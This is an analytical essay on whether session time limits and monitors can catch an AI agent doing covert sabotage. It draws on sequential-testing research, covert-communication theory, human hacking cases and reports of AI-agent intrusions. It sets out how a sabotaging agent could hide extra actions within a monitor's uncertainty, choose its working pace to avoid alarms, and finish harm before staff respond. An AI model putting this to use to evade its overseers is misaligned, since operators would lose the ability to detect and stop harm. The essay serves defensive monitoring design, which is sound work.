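
Working faster can make sabotage easier to detect even if the monitor doesn't measure time, provided that haste causes mistakes. For example, an agent's commands might fail 20% of the time normally, 25% during careful sabotage and 30% during hurried sabotage. The monitor would need about 610 commands to detect the careful kind and 160 to detect the hurried kind. If the sabotage takes only 50 commands, however, either kind would probably be over before the monitor detected it.

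*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential testing to AI agents. A separate verifier model scores each step of an agent's work, and the test estimates how much more likely those scores are in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. Across six datasets and three agents, the method caught more failing runs, and stopped them earlier, than simpler ways of using the same scores. However, the runs failed because of ordinary mistakes. An agent that completes its assigned task and also plants a flaw would count as a success.

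### Why attackers may split into fast and slow

In the hazard model, each job has one safest duration, but Mandiant's cases include both criminals who want immediate impact and spies who stay for months. A monitor with a threshold can lead even attackers with the same goal to divide between working quickly and working slowly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers want to copy as many files as possible. Anyone who copies more than ten files a day sets off an alarm, and the defenders remove them two days after the copying starts. Anyone who copies ten or fewer faces a baseline hazard of 0.01 a day and stays for 100 days on average.

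| Files copied per day | Average stay | Files copied in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2 days | 40 |
| 500 | 2 days | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 2,000 |

In this example, the worst choice for an attacker is to copy files slightly too fast. An attacker who can copy more than 500 files a day does best at full speed, and everyone else does best at ten a day. No attacker therefore chooses a rate between ten and 500, even though none has an inherent preference for working slowly or noisily. Defenders then need both quick alarms for large bursts and slower searches through old logs for patient attackers.

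A two-day limit cuts the slow attacker's haul from about 1,000 files to 20 but leaves the fast attacker's at 2,000. If the slow attacker can take 1,000 files a day but had avoided doing so because it had much to lose from discovery, the limit may push it to work at that speed. This would expose the attacker, but the defenders would get their evidence only after losing 2,000 files.

Simulated attacks on traffic signals show the same conflict between early detection and low damage. In *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018), attacks that changed more of the signal schedule were often caught sooner, but they also blocked more traffic in total before detection. This total rose steadily with the strength of the attack. An operator who judged a time limit by how quickly alarms followed an attack could therefore conclude that the limit was working while the damage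 grew.

### When the monitor doesn't know what is normal

All of these results assume that the monitor can tell ordinary work from harmful work, at least on average. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) states the condition precisely for one class of channels. The square-root law holds unless some mixture of the signals Alice can send looks to Willie exactly like silence, in which case he has nothing to detect.

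The law can also fail when the monitor is uncertain about the background. In the example of the agent that issues 1,000 commands a day, suppose the monitor doesn't know whether the normal average is 1,000 or 1,010. The agent can then hide about ten extra commands every day, however long the monitor watches. Over 100 days, that adds up to about 1,000 extra commands instead of 100. Cutting the time to a quarter now cuts the number of commands the agent can hide to a quarter, so a time limit still reduces the harm, but only in the same proportion as it would reduce any other work.

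Researchers have proved versions of this for radio. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) cites a proof that hidden messages can grow in proportion to *n* if Willie is unsure how strong the noise is and can only check whether the total power passes a threshold. The same paper extends the result to any detector Willie might use, provided a jammer adds noise. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) gives the general reason. Willie has to average over several possible backgrounds to predict what he would hear when nobody is transmitting, and Alice may be able to match that average while she transmits.

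These results may overstate how safe Alice is. He, Yan and Zhou (2016) object in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* that the earlier proof assumed the noise level that is worst for Willie. Alice can't count on that noise level, so the proof doesn't guarantee her any particular degree of cover. Likewise, an agent that relies on its monitor being confused has no guaranteed degree of cover.

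Normal behavior also changes. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, noted that machines and services on many networks now come and go. A failed connection is weaker evidence of scanning if the server was there yesterday. A time limit can also change normal behavior, since honest agents have to hurry too. If a limit cuts the available time to a quarter but doubles the day-to-day variation in honest work, the hidden capacity under the square-root law stays the same.

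Sadhuka and colleagues' method needs a minimum number of successful runs to learn what normal looks like before it can raise an alarm. Their formula requires 299 successful runs for 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1%. The method also needs failed runs to learn what failure looks like. Failed runs are easy to collect, but confirmed examples of covert sabotage are scarce, and staged ones may not resemble real sabotage. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative hypothesis can leave a sequential test powerless even when something is wrong. A monitor trained to recognise rushed sabotage might accumulate no evidence against an agent that had time to spare.

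The quality of the scores a monitor uses can matter more than the choice of test. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential tests with a simple rule that raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a threshold. On solutions to mathematics problems, both methods caught more than 90% of one model's wrong answers at a false alarm rate of about 30% when they used scores from a dedicated checking model. They caught about half when they used only the solving model's confidence in its own words.

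### When one act is enough

The models also assume that harm builds up over many actions. If a single command deletes a company's backups, *W* is 1. With the original numbers, the safest duration in the hazard model then falls to 2.4 hours and the chance of detection to 0.2%. A time limit longer than 2.4 hours has no effect, and the total risk is tiny in any case. The port-scan detector needs at least four attempts to reach a decision, so it can't flag a single command.

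An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes before the harm is done. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematics tests, the simple rule flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the sequential tests often caught more of them but much later. Flagging a wrong answer halfway through is early enough to save the reader some trouble, but it would be too late if an agent deleted a backup at its first step.

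The planted flaw in the shop's login page is an intermediate case. It may take only one bad line, but that line stays in the code, where anyone can examine it after the agent's session ends. The hazard model covers only the time until the intruder leaves, so it excludes the risk of later discovery. A time limit affects that risk only if hurrying made the line worse.

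## Have deadlines made human attackers easier to catch?

There is little good evidence that deadlines make human attackers easier to catch. Several well-known operations nearly allow a fair comparison between attackers with more time and attackers with less, but in each case something else also changed, often the number of targets or how much the attackers cared about secrecy. Laboratory experiments could separate these causes, but in the main ones so far, participants all had the same amount of time.

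### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems rely on. In 2024 an attacker using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it that would have let them run commands on other people's servers without logging in. Like the coding agent on the shop's login page, Jia Tan had legitimate access and did real work.

Jia Tan spent nearly 28 months preparing the attack, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless. Over the following months, other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's maintainer was too slow and urged him to hand over control. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022, and added the backdoor on 23 February 2024.

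Jia Tan then had a deadline. The backdoor could reach the login service only on systems that connected that service to systemd, a program that starts and manages other services. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd that would apparently have cut this route, which the project accepted on 5 March. Meanwhile, users of Red Hat's versions of Linux had started to see memory errors at the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a repaired version on 9 March, and by the end of the month Jia Tan and a helper account were pressing two other Linux distributions, Debian and Ubuntu, to adopt it.

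On 28 March the developer Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor after noticing oddly high processor use during logins. Codenotary's *xz a textbook case* puts the login delay at about half a second per attempt.

The dates give little support to the idea that the systemd change made Jia Tan hurry and that hurrying caused the delay. The first version with the backdoor came out on 24 February, five days before the systemd proposal. Developers had mentioned the change twice in late January, so Jia Tan may have known about it, but would then have been hurrying for at most about the last four weeks of a 28-month operation. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the coming change may have sped up the attack, but that was speculation.

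The repair in March was quick, but it probably didn't cause the slow logins either. Freund wrote on 29 March that he had found the problem "over the last weeks", and Debian, whose package he was using, had adopted the repaired version only two days earlier, so the slow logins almost certainly began with the February version.

The push for adoption is also weak evidence of haste. Jia Tan began asking Fedora, another distribution, to take the February version two days before the systemd change was proposed. The helper account didn't approach Debian until 25 March, almost three weeks after systemd had accepted the change.

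Nobody knows how fast the logins would have been if Jia Tan had spent another three months on the code. A backdoor that does extra work at every login might be slow however carefully its maker builds it. The deadline still mattered, because an attacker who waited would have lost the route. The systemd change could therefore have prevented the harm even if Freund had noticed nothing.

### Stuxnet's two versions

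The makers of Stuxnet, a malicious program, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran in two different ways. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) compares the two versions. The earlier one, uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007, raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges to wear them out while the control room saw normal readings. It broke off each attack before the damage became obvious. No antivirus company understood it at the time.

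The later version appeared in 2009 and changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. It raised their speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them to 120 before speeding them up again. Langner points out that staff could have heard the changes in speed if they had taken off their ear protection. The new version also copied itself between computers, using previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates, which made it stand out to any researcher who found it. A little-known Belarusian antivirus firm found it in 2010. Langner thinks researchers might never have discovered the earlier version without the later one, which still contained its code.

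The attackers became more conspicuous and then got caught, but nothing in Langner's account suggests that they were short of time. He offers several explanations for the change:

- The attackers may have lost the people who used to carry the program into the plant.
- A different organisation, with its own stock of Windows exploits, may have taken over.
- The first version may not have achieved anything.
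- The sponsors may have stopped fearing discovery, or even seen some benefit in showing the world what they could do.

Lost access best explains the self-copying, which put the program on computers in Belarus. Lost access doesn't explain why the attackers treated the centrifuges so much more crudely, which fits better with a new team or less fear of discovery. A team that needed quick results would probably have used code the attackers already had, which could have disabled the plant's protection system and turned gradual wear into sudden destruction. The later attack didn't use that code, although haste could also explain the choice of a simpler attack.

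The contrast between the versions may also be smaller than Langner believes. He reads the pressure attack as a careful attempt to shorten the centrifuges' lives, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* describes it as an attempt to raise the pressure enough to damage or destroy them. On that reading, the first version was well hidden, but its attack was not especially gentle.

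### The subversive trilemma

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) theorizes that hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control because they work by secretly exploiting systems that other people designed. Speed depends on how long an operation takes to produce its effects. Intensity covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the hackers' hold over the target system and over the effects they produce through it. A gain in one tends to reduce the other two. Hackers with less time for reconnaissance, he argues, make more mistakes and are more likely to be discovered.

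Maschmeyer measures control by whether hackers are discovered early, whether they produce the intended effect, how quickly the victim undoes it, and whether they cause collateral damage. Deadlines that made hackers fail would therefore support his theory as much as deadlines that exposed them, but only exposure would help a monitor.

He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that he attributes to groups working for Russia:

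| Operation | Months of preparation | Discovered early? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | No | Computers down for up to 20 hours, vote unaffected |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | Yes | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | Yes | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | Yes | Data destroyed on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine |
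| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | No | About 200 targets disrupted, reversibly |

Judged only by when they were discovered, these cases are weak evidence against the theory. Victims discovered both of the slowest operations early, but not the fastest. The three operations discovered early had taken about 19 months on average, and the other two 7.5 months. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the grid attacks were also technically the hardest. Still, the hazard model would predict this result if a long stay itself adds risk. Slow work may even leave a recognisable trace. *Stealth tactics in cyber-attack* (Jones, 2025) found that attacks often came after harmless-looking traffic with unusually long pauses, which a detector could look for.

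All the power companies affected by the 2015 blackout noticed the intrusion months beforehand, but none of them reported it or acted on it.

The election attack is the only one of the five with a deadline that the hackers clearly couldn't move. Ukraine unexpectedly announced the vote in March 2014 and held it on 25 May. The hackers disabled the election commission's computers on 21 May but overlooked its backups, so staff restored the system before polling day. Haste is a plausible reason for that oversight. If so, the deadline made the attack less effective but no easier to catch beforehand. However, hackers with more time have also made mistakes. Those behind the 2016 grid attack prepared for 31 months and still sent commands to the wrong network addresses.

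NotPetya and BadRabbit are the best-matched pair, because the same group, Sandworm, built both from largely the same code. NotPetya took six months and was discovered early, while BadRabbit took twelve and was not, as Maschmeyer's theory predicts. But NotPetya spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers, and Sandworm designed BadRabbit not to, so BadRabbit had far fewer victims who might notice something.

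The months of preparation are also a poor measure of how rushed Sandworm was. It apparently started BadRabbit around September 2016 and NotPetya that December, so it was preparing both for six months. BadRabbit may have taken longer just because it had to wait for NotPetya.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, argues that the trilemma should include secrecy as a fourth variable, because attackers choose how much of it they need. He contrasts the Russian spies who worked slowly to stay hidden when they broke into the software company SolarWinds with Chinese groups that ignored secrecy to gain speed and reach when they broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021. If attackers can succeed without secrecy, a deadline may make them easier to detect but not stop them. Healey also thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks that reach thousands of organisations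 at once, the combined effect of many small attacks, and the help attackers may get from new technology.

In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) treats secrecy as a precondition that hackers must maintain until their attack takes effect. The work of maintaining it reduces their speed, intensity and control. He accepts that technology may change how severe these trade-offs are, but doubts that it will remove them.

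Neslony (2026), an Air Force officer who spent two decades in American cyber operations, rejects that view in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*. He writes that the trade-off is "not a law of physics" but a result of how US Cyber Command trains and organises its people. He says its best operators, of whom there are only dozens, build their own tools and consistently achieve speed, intensity and control together. This is an insider's judgment, without figures on how often those operators get caught. If he is right, deadlines mostly expose attackers of ordinary skill, and the mistakes of hurried humans may be a poor guide to what a very capable AI agent would do.

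### Attacks that outran the defenders

The Exchange attacks come close to a natural experiment, because hackers exploited the same flaws slowly at first and then in a rush. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates the first known attack to 3 January 2021. Krebs on Security (2021) gives the later dates. The security firm Volexity warned Microsoft on 2 February, and Microsoft later planned to release a fix on 9 March. On 26 and 27 February, the targeted break-ins turned into a worldwide scan for vulnerable servers. Microsoft then brought the fix forward to 2 March.

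Matthieu Faou of the security firm ESET told TechTarget that attackers "were racing against the clock" to get into servers before owners installed the fix. Rapid7 (2021), which monitors its customers' networks, started seeing alerts around midnight on 27 February. The hurried phase produced alerts within about two days, after a quiet phase that had gone on for 30 days before Volexity warned Microsoft.

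Haste seems to have exposed the attackers, but the number of targets rose at the same time. More victims, like repeated attempts, mean more chances for somebody to notice, even if the hackers treat each server as carefully as before. The group of attackers had also changed. Faou said that several other groups had obtained the means to exploit the flaws by the end of February.

Discovery may also have caused the haste. Maschmeyer thinks the hackers expanded their campaign because Volexity had detected them. Once a fix was on its way, they would gain little by staying hidden and could benefit from reaching more servers before it arrived. It is unclear how they knew they had been detected, because Volexity's warning in early February went to Microsoft. SC Media reported that it was also unclear whether a wave of automated break-ins in early March started before or after Microsoft announced the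 fix.

Either way, the alarms came too late for many victims. According to Healey, more than 30,000 servers were compromised. Unit 42 estimated that over 125,000 servers worldwide still lacked the fix on 8 March, and warned that installing it wouldn't remove intruders who were already inside.

NotPetya left its victims even less time. Sandworm slipped it into an update of a popular Ukrainian accounting program on 22 June 2017 and activated it five days later, so defenders could in principle have found it in between. Once active, it spread across networks almost instantly and permanently destroyed data. Maschmeyer estimates that it cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP that year. In the 2015 grid attack, by contrast, staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

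Maschmeyer counts NotPetya as a loss of control because it spread to 65 countries, including Russia, and led to American sanctions. The attack was conspicuous, but its victims had already lost their files by the time they saw the false ransom demand.

### Experiments on human attackers

Experimenters can give every attacker the same goal and the same defences, which never happens in real incidents. The Tularosa study, described in *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), did this with professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. Participants spent two days attacking identical copies of a simulated network. Some faced decoys, which are fake machines meant to attract intruders, some were only told that there might be deception, some got both the decoys and the warning, and some got neither.

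Deception reduced participants' progress toward real targets, and those who believed in it more often expressed confusion, self-doubt and frustration. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes a thesis by Ferguson-Walter, which found that participants who faced decoys without being warned about them set off significantly more alerts by scanning, probing and touching them. The condition participants were in accounted for about 18% of the variation in alerts, by one standard measure. The unwarned participants had as much time as everyone else, and gave themselves away because they misunderstood the network.

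ReSCIND, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tries to hinder hackers by exploiting their psychological biases. In one of its projects, Beltz, Chen and colleagues had 61 people break into a simulated small-business network and steal data (*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, 2025). Each worked for two eight-hour days (*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, 2025). A control group of 20 attacked the plain network. The other 41, in two rounds, attacked a version with planted cues, called "triggers", meant to provoke bad decisions.

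The triggers made participants waste effort. In the second round, participants with triggers aimed about 50% of their commands at machines on the route to the data, compared with 68% in the control group. They also got less far into the network, although that result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.0495). The trigger group set off more intrusion alerts on the machine where Beltz and colleagues compared them (p = 0.038). The effect on speed was less clear, since participants who came across fake administrator accounts took about as long as the others to first gain higher privileges.

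One trigger, a note, bears directly on haste. It offered login details that were quick to try but risky, along with a slower, more reliable way in. Of the 17 people who found the note, 12 interacted with it. Its presence was associated with an increase in alerts of about one standard deviation, the largest of any trigger in that analysis. A password-protected decoy file, which could delay people for a long time, was associated with a decrease of 0.85 standard deviations.

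So attackers who take a risky shortcut may be easier to detect than attackers stuck on a slow puzzle. But Beltz and colleagues warn that the effects of overlapping triggers are hard to separate. The trigger group may also have set off more alerts only because it spent longer on that machine, in which case each action was no more conspicuous than before.

In another ReSCIND experiment, Operation 418, researchers sent participants simulated maintenance alerts during the attack to see how they adapted, according to *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025). Jia Tan was in a similar position when the systemd change came up, but the analysis was about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, not detection.

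None of these experiments was designed to compare a short time limit with a long one. Beltz and colleagues suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue might build up and make attackers more prone to bias. Their example is a single participant who interacted with more triggers toward the end of the second day, and they acknowledge that this person may just have reached the triggers late.

GAMBiT already had most of what a direct test would need. Researchers could give half the participants four hours and the other half sixteen, then compare alerts per command as well as total alerts, since people with less time will type fewer commands. But they would need more participants. With 20 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if hurrying changed the alert rate by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology.

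## Can a time limit constrain an agent that works at machine speed?

Even if hurrying makes an attacker set off more alarms, someone still has to respond before the attacker finishes. This is harder when the attacker is an AI agent. In several intrusions in 2025 and 2026, agents did in minutes or hours what takes people days. A time limit has to be very short to stop an agent that fast, and one that short can leave the people watching the agent no time to act.

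### Protection, detection and response

The security writer Winn Schwartau proposed measuring defences in units of time in *Time-based security explained* (1998). Let *P* be the time for which the protection holds an attacker up, *D* the time until someone or something detects the attack, and *R* the time from detection until somebody stops it. The defence works if

*P* > *D* + *R*.

With no protection at all, the attacker has free access for *D* + *R*, which Schwartau calls the exposure time.

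In a later essay, Schwartau gives the example of a jewelry store whose window offers no protection. The alarm detects the broken glass in one second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, so they have 121 seconds to steal what they can. Forcing them out after two minutes would make almost no difference, because they already plan to leave by then.

In his example for computer networks, Schwartau assumes that software detects an intrusion in ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five more to reach a keyboard, and the repair takes another two. The total exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that he chose five minutes to avoid embarrassing his audiences. He has seen notification alone take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

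Even immediate detection can achieve little if no one is ready to respond. In February 2014 a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight, told ground control about it and landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force didn't start work until eight, so no Swiss fighter escorted the plane.

Schwartau leaves insiders out of this calculation, and an AI agent is an insider. It has no outer defenses to break through, so *P* is just the time the harm takes once the session has started. A session limit works like an automatic response that removes the agent at a fixed time, whether or not anybody has noticed anything, but it doesn't make the harm take longer. With a session limit, the exposure time is the limit or *D* + *R*, whichever is shorter.

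A limit is therefore useful to an operator who responds slowly, but it works by prevention and would work equally well with no monitor. The limit exposes the agent only if it shortens *D* by pushing the agent into conspicuous work, and if *D* + *R* is then no longer than the time the hurried work takes.

### How fast are AI-run intrusions?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to do most of the hacking. *Attack window compression* (2025), a blog post about the report, notes that the AI took one to four hours to write attack code for the weaknesses it had found, check that the code worked and document the results. The human attackers spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving this work.

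The security firm CrowdStrike profiled four more attackers on 21 October 2026. It had traced them between May and August, and all four used Claude Code. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one who compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. One agent chose the tasks and a second carried them out. In one network, firewalls or access controls blocked the agent's first attempt, and it switched to another approach 29 seconds later. After another 17 minutes it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

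The blocked attempt came about seventeen and a half minutes before the theft and could have served as a warning. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it in 60, but Adam Meyers, who runs the firm's work on adversaries, told Columbus that the rule "is kind of dead". In this case, a team that met all three targets could have fixed the intrusion more than 40 minutes after the theft.

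AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, according to Meyers, while a person issues dozens. At that rate, an agent could issue 3,000 commands in a two-hour session, which would take a person typing 40 an hour about nine working days.

In July 2026, Amazon recorded an agent carrying out a complete attack on a decoy system, or honeypot, in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that the decoy logged 94 events and no syntax errors, and that the agent could respond in less than half a second. This matters if haste is supposed to expose attackers by causing more mistakes, because the agent worked fast without making any of the simplest kind. It may still have made mistakes of judgment, arguably including the attack on a decoy.

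Attacks on real organisations have mostly taken longer. In a breach that Unit 42 investigated, agents used more than 50 known techniques in under ten hours. They mapped the victim's network, searched its source code and took over the master keys to its cloud AI systems. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) compares this with about two weeks for a human red team. Part of this account relies on the attacker's claims, because Unit 42 learned about the AI models during negotiations.

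ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents plan and carry out hacking steps, gives a similar range. *Microsoft lists Salt Typhoon among ARTEX users* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Microsoft found ARTEX can gain privileged access within minutes, depending on its configuration and the victim's defences. Gaining that access took up to three hours in several real intrusions by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes the framework as speeding up work that groups using it were already doing.

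Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2026 makes the same point more broadly. According to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026), which summarizes the report, AI lets attackers use existing methods to find passwords, move between machines and take data out in minutes instead of days.

All of this evidence overrepresents attackers who are fast or careless. CrowdStrike could study its four attackers because each had left the agent software in an open directory on the internet. Attackers who run agents slowly or secure their own servers are less likely to appear in such a report.

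CrowdStrike's average breakout time, the best-known measure of attackers' speed, is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The average fell from 118 minutes in the company's 2018 report to 29 minutes in its 2026 report, but it had nearly halved before attackers had capable agents. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives averages of 84 minutes for 2022 and 62 for 2023. Palmer points to criminals who log in with stolen passwords and so skip much of the work. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, which CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described as "human speed with better tools".

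Rapid7's *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks* (2026) also finds that attackers have adopted agents more slowly than the technology would allow. This is somewhat reassuring for a hospital worried about break-ins, but not for the operator of a coding agent, because everything that agent does happens at machine speed.

### Nineteen minutes to detect, 28 hours to contain

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a nonprofit whose volunteers find and report security flaws in other organisations' systems. In September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to break into its helpdesk software. They went from an ordinary account on the server to full control "in seconds, due to the agentic part of this hack", according to a DIVD statement quoted in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure* (Muncaster, 2026).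 AI agents ran the rest of the attack and copied data, including volunteers' email addresses.

DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes, according to its published response times, which Columbus reports. Its first response took 19 hours, during which the team worked out a plan, and containment took another nine hours. The volunteers had to assemble in person.

The sources agree less about the dates than the times. Columbus puts the attack on 21 September, and DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident response team, lists the case from 22 September. Muncaster writes that the institute noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, which can't be right if detection took 19 minutes. He may have taken the date from the institute's first blog post on the case, published that day.

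Run one after another, the three stages take 28 hours and 19 minutes, and detection accounts for about 1% of that. If the agents had been noisy enough for DIVD to spot them instantly, it would have contained the attack 19 minutes sooner. Halving the volunteers' response time would have saved 14 hours.

Schwartau's inequality failed for the helpdesk server, where *P* was a matter of seconds, but held for much of the rest of the institute's systems. DIVD credits its response team and the barriers between its network segments with keeping the attackers from going deeper. The barriers slowed the agents' remaining work enough for a group of volunteers to gather in one room, but didn't make the agents easier to detect.

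A two-hour limit on the attackers, if anybody could have imposed one, would have cut their access time by 93%. It would not have depended on the monitor, which had raised an alarm that nobody would have answered for another 17 hours. How much harm the limit would have prevented depends on when the agents copied the data, and it would have prevented very little if they did so in the first hour.

DIVD is a small organisation, and a company with staff on duty at night would respond faster. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies ask whether a slow attack starting at two in the morning on a Saturday would get anyone paged within the hour. Columbus proposes that operators of AI agents time how quickly their security team can shut down one of their own agents, which he calls agent revocation time. An operator can switch off its own agent directly, which it could not do to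 a criminal intruder, so *R* could be a few seconds if somebody has authorised the shutdown in advance.

### Does machine speed give an agent away?

An agent's speed can help defenders detect it. A user account that usually issues 30 commands an hour is easy to notice if it suddenly issues 1,500. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, the AI made requests at a rate that no human hacker could sustain. A deadline might therefore expose an attacker if it has to work that fast to finish in time.

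But a rate like that only shows that a machine is at work. Security Magazine describes research on an attack whose transcript showed commands arriving less than a second apart from six internet addresses. The researchers considered it obvious that software had run the attack. They wanted to know whether somebody had written the script beforehand or a language model was choosing the commands as it went. They relied on clues such as a planning comment that had leaked into the commands, and on the way the attack improvised against a target it hadn't identified in advance.

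The operator of a coding agent already knows it is a machine, so its speed alone isn't suspicious. Honest agents also issue commands every few seconds, so a monitor has to treat 1,500 commands an hour as normal.

Only a very tight deadline would force an agent that had broken into a network of human users to work conspicuously fast. If each of the 94 events in the attack on Amazon's decoy was one command, an agent with two hours could spread them out at 47 an hour, which is within the range of a busy person. It would have to reach 500 an hour only if the limit were about 11 minutes.

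An agent's actions provide more useful clues. DIVD found notes in the attackers' scripts in which the agent justified its actions and explained why they weren't really phishing, "something a human attacker wouldn't bother with". An operator can also read such notes in its own agent's transcript. They seem to have little to do with time pressure, though, and a tighter limit might well produce fewer of them, since writing them takes time.

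Gabrielle Hempel of the security firm Exabeam told Palmer that context is the one advantage defenders have, because they know the business and how its users normally behave. The operator of a coding agent has more context than most defenders, having written the assignment. If the agent is assigned to repair a login page and opens the payroll records, that is suspicious no matter how fast it works.

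Speed also makes the context harder to use. A person who spent ten seconds on each command would need more than four hours to review one hour of an agent's work at Meyers' rate. Another of SANS' questions for companies is about an incident that produces more evidence in a weekend than the team normally reviews in a quarter. The operator can instead have a second AI model read everything, which brings *D* down to machine speed too, but then the quality of that model's judgment matters more than the length of the session.

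Some evidence may never reach a monitor. According to Robinson, detecting ARTEX depends on logs that some organisations don't collect by default. Without those logs, *D* has no upper bound, regardless of noise.

### How much work fits into an hour?

A limit of one or two hours may be less strict than it sounds, because people judge it by what they could do in that time and an AI agent may do much more. A better guide is the model's time horizon, as estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two working days, and it may finish them far faster.

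Converting a horizon into clock time also requires an estimate of how fast the agent works. The breach that Unit 42 investigated gives a rough figure. The agents did in ten hours what would take a red team two weeks, or 80 hours at eight hours a day, so they were about eight times as fast. This probably understates their speed relative to one person, because a red team usually has several members. The ratio of command rates is closer to 40, but an agent may use many commands where a person would stop and think.

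At eight times human speed, a two-hour session holds 16 hours of human work. Whether the limit restrains the model then depends on its horizon:

| Model's time horizon (human time) | Time the agent needs at eight times human speed | Does a two-hour limit cut the work short? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.5 minutes | No |
| 16 hours | 2 hours | Only just |
| 40 hours | 5 hours | Yes |

The first row roughly matches the best models at the time METR published its first estimates in March 2025. A two-hour limit would not have constrained them, because they reached the end of their ability within minutes. A time limit matters more for a more capable model, which can make use of a long session, but only while horizons grow faster than speed. If the model with the 40-hour horizon worked 40 times as fast as a person, it would finish a 40-hour task in an hour.

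Covert sabotage may take more or less work than any of these rows suggests. An agent that must avoid getting caught presumably wants a better than 50% chance of success, and the horizon is shorter at higher reliability. The agent also has to do its assigned job in the same session. But METR's tasks are complete pieces of work, while the flaw in the shop's login page might be a few lines of code.

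Elapsed time is also a poor measure of total work when several agents run at once. The AI in the espionage campaign worked on multiple targets at the same time, and the attacker in Unit 42's case ran agents in parallel. Ten agents with an hour each have ten hours of agent time, or 80 hours of human work at the rate above. A cap on their combined tokens or commands would limit that work more directly.

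### Limits shorter than the response time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent plans some harm that would take it an hour at a comfortable pace and 15 minutes at full speed. The monitor raises an alarm once the agent has done a third of the harmful work, so the alarm comes sooner if the agent hurries. The operator's staff then need 30 minutes to stop the agent.

| Time limit | Alarm after | Staff ready to stop it after | Harm complete after | Result |
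|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min | 50 min | 60 min | Staff stop the agent |
| 50 min | 17 min | 47 min | 50 min | Staff stop the agent |
| 40 min | 13 min | 43 min | 40 min | Staff are too late |
| 20 min | 7 min | 37 min | 20 min | Staff are too late |
| 10 min | 5 min | 35 min | Never | The limit stops the agent |

The operator in this example would be safe with no limit or a ten-minute limit, but the agent succeeds under any limit between 15 and 45 minutes. The alarm does come sooner under these limits, as the argument for limits predicts, but the agent completes the harm even sooner. More noise would help only up to a point, because staff who need 30 minutes to respond could not stop a 20-minute attack even if the monitor spotted the hurried agent at once.

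The example assumes that the agent doesn't know how slow the staff are. If it knew, it would work quickly even without a limit, like the robbers in the jewelry store. The 50-minute limit also leaves the staff only three minutes to spare, which makes a safe arrangement fragile without any benefit.

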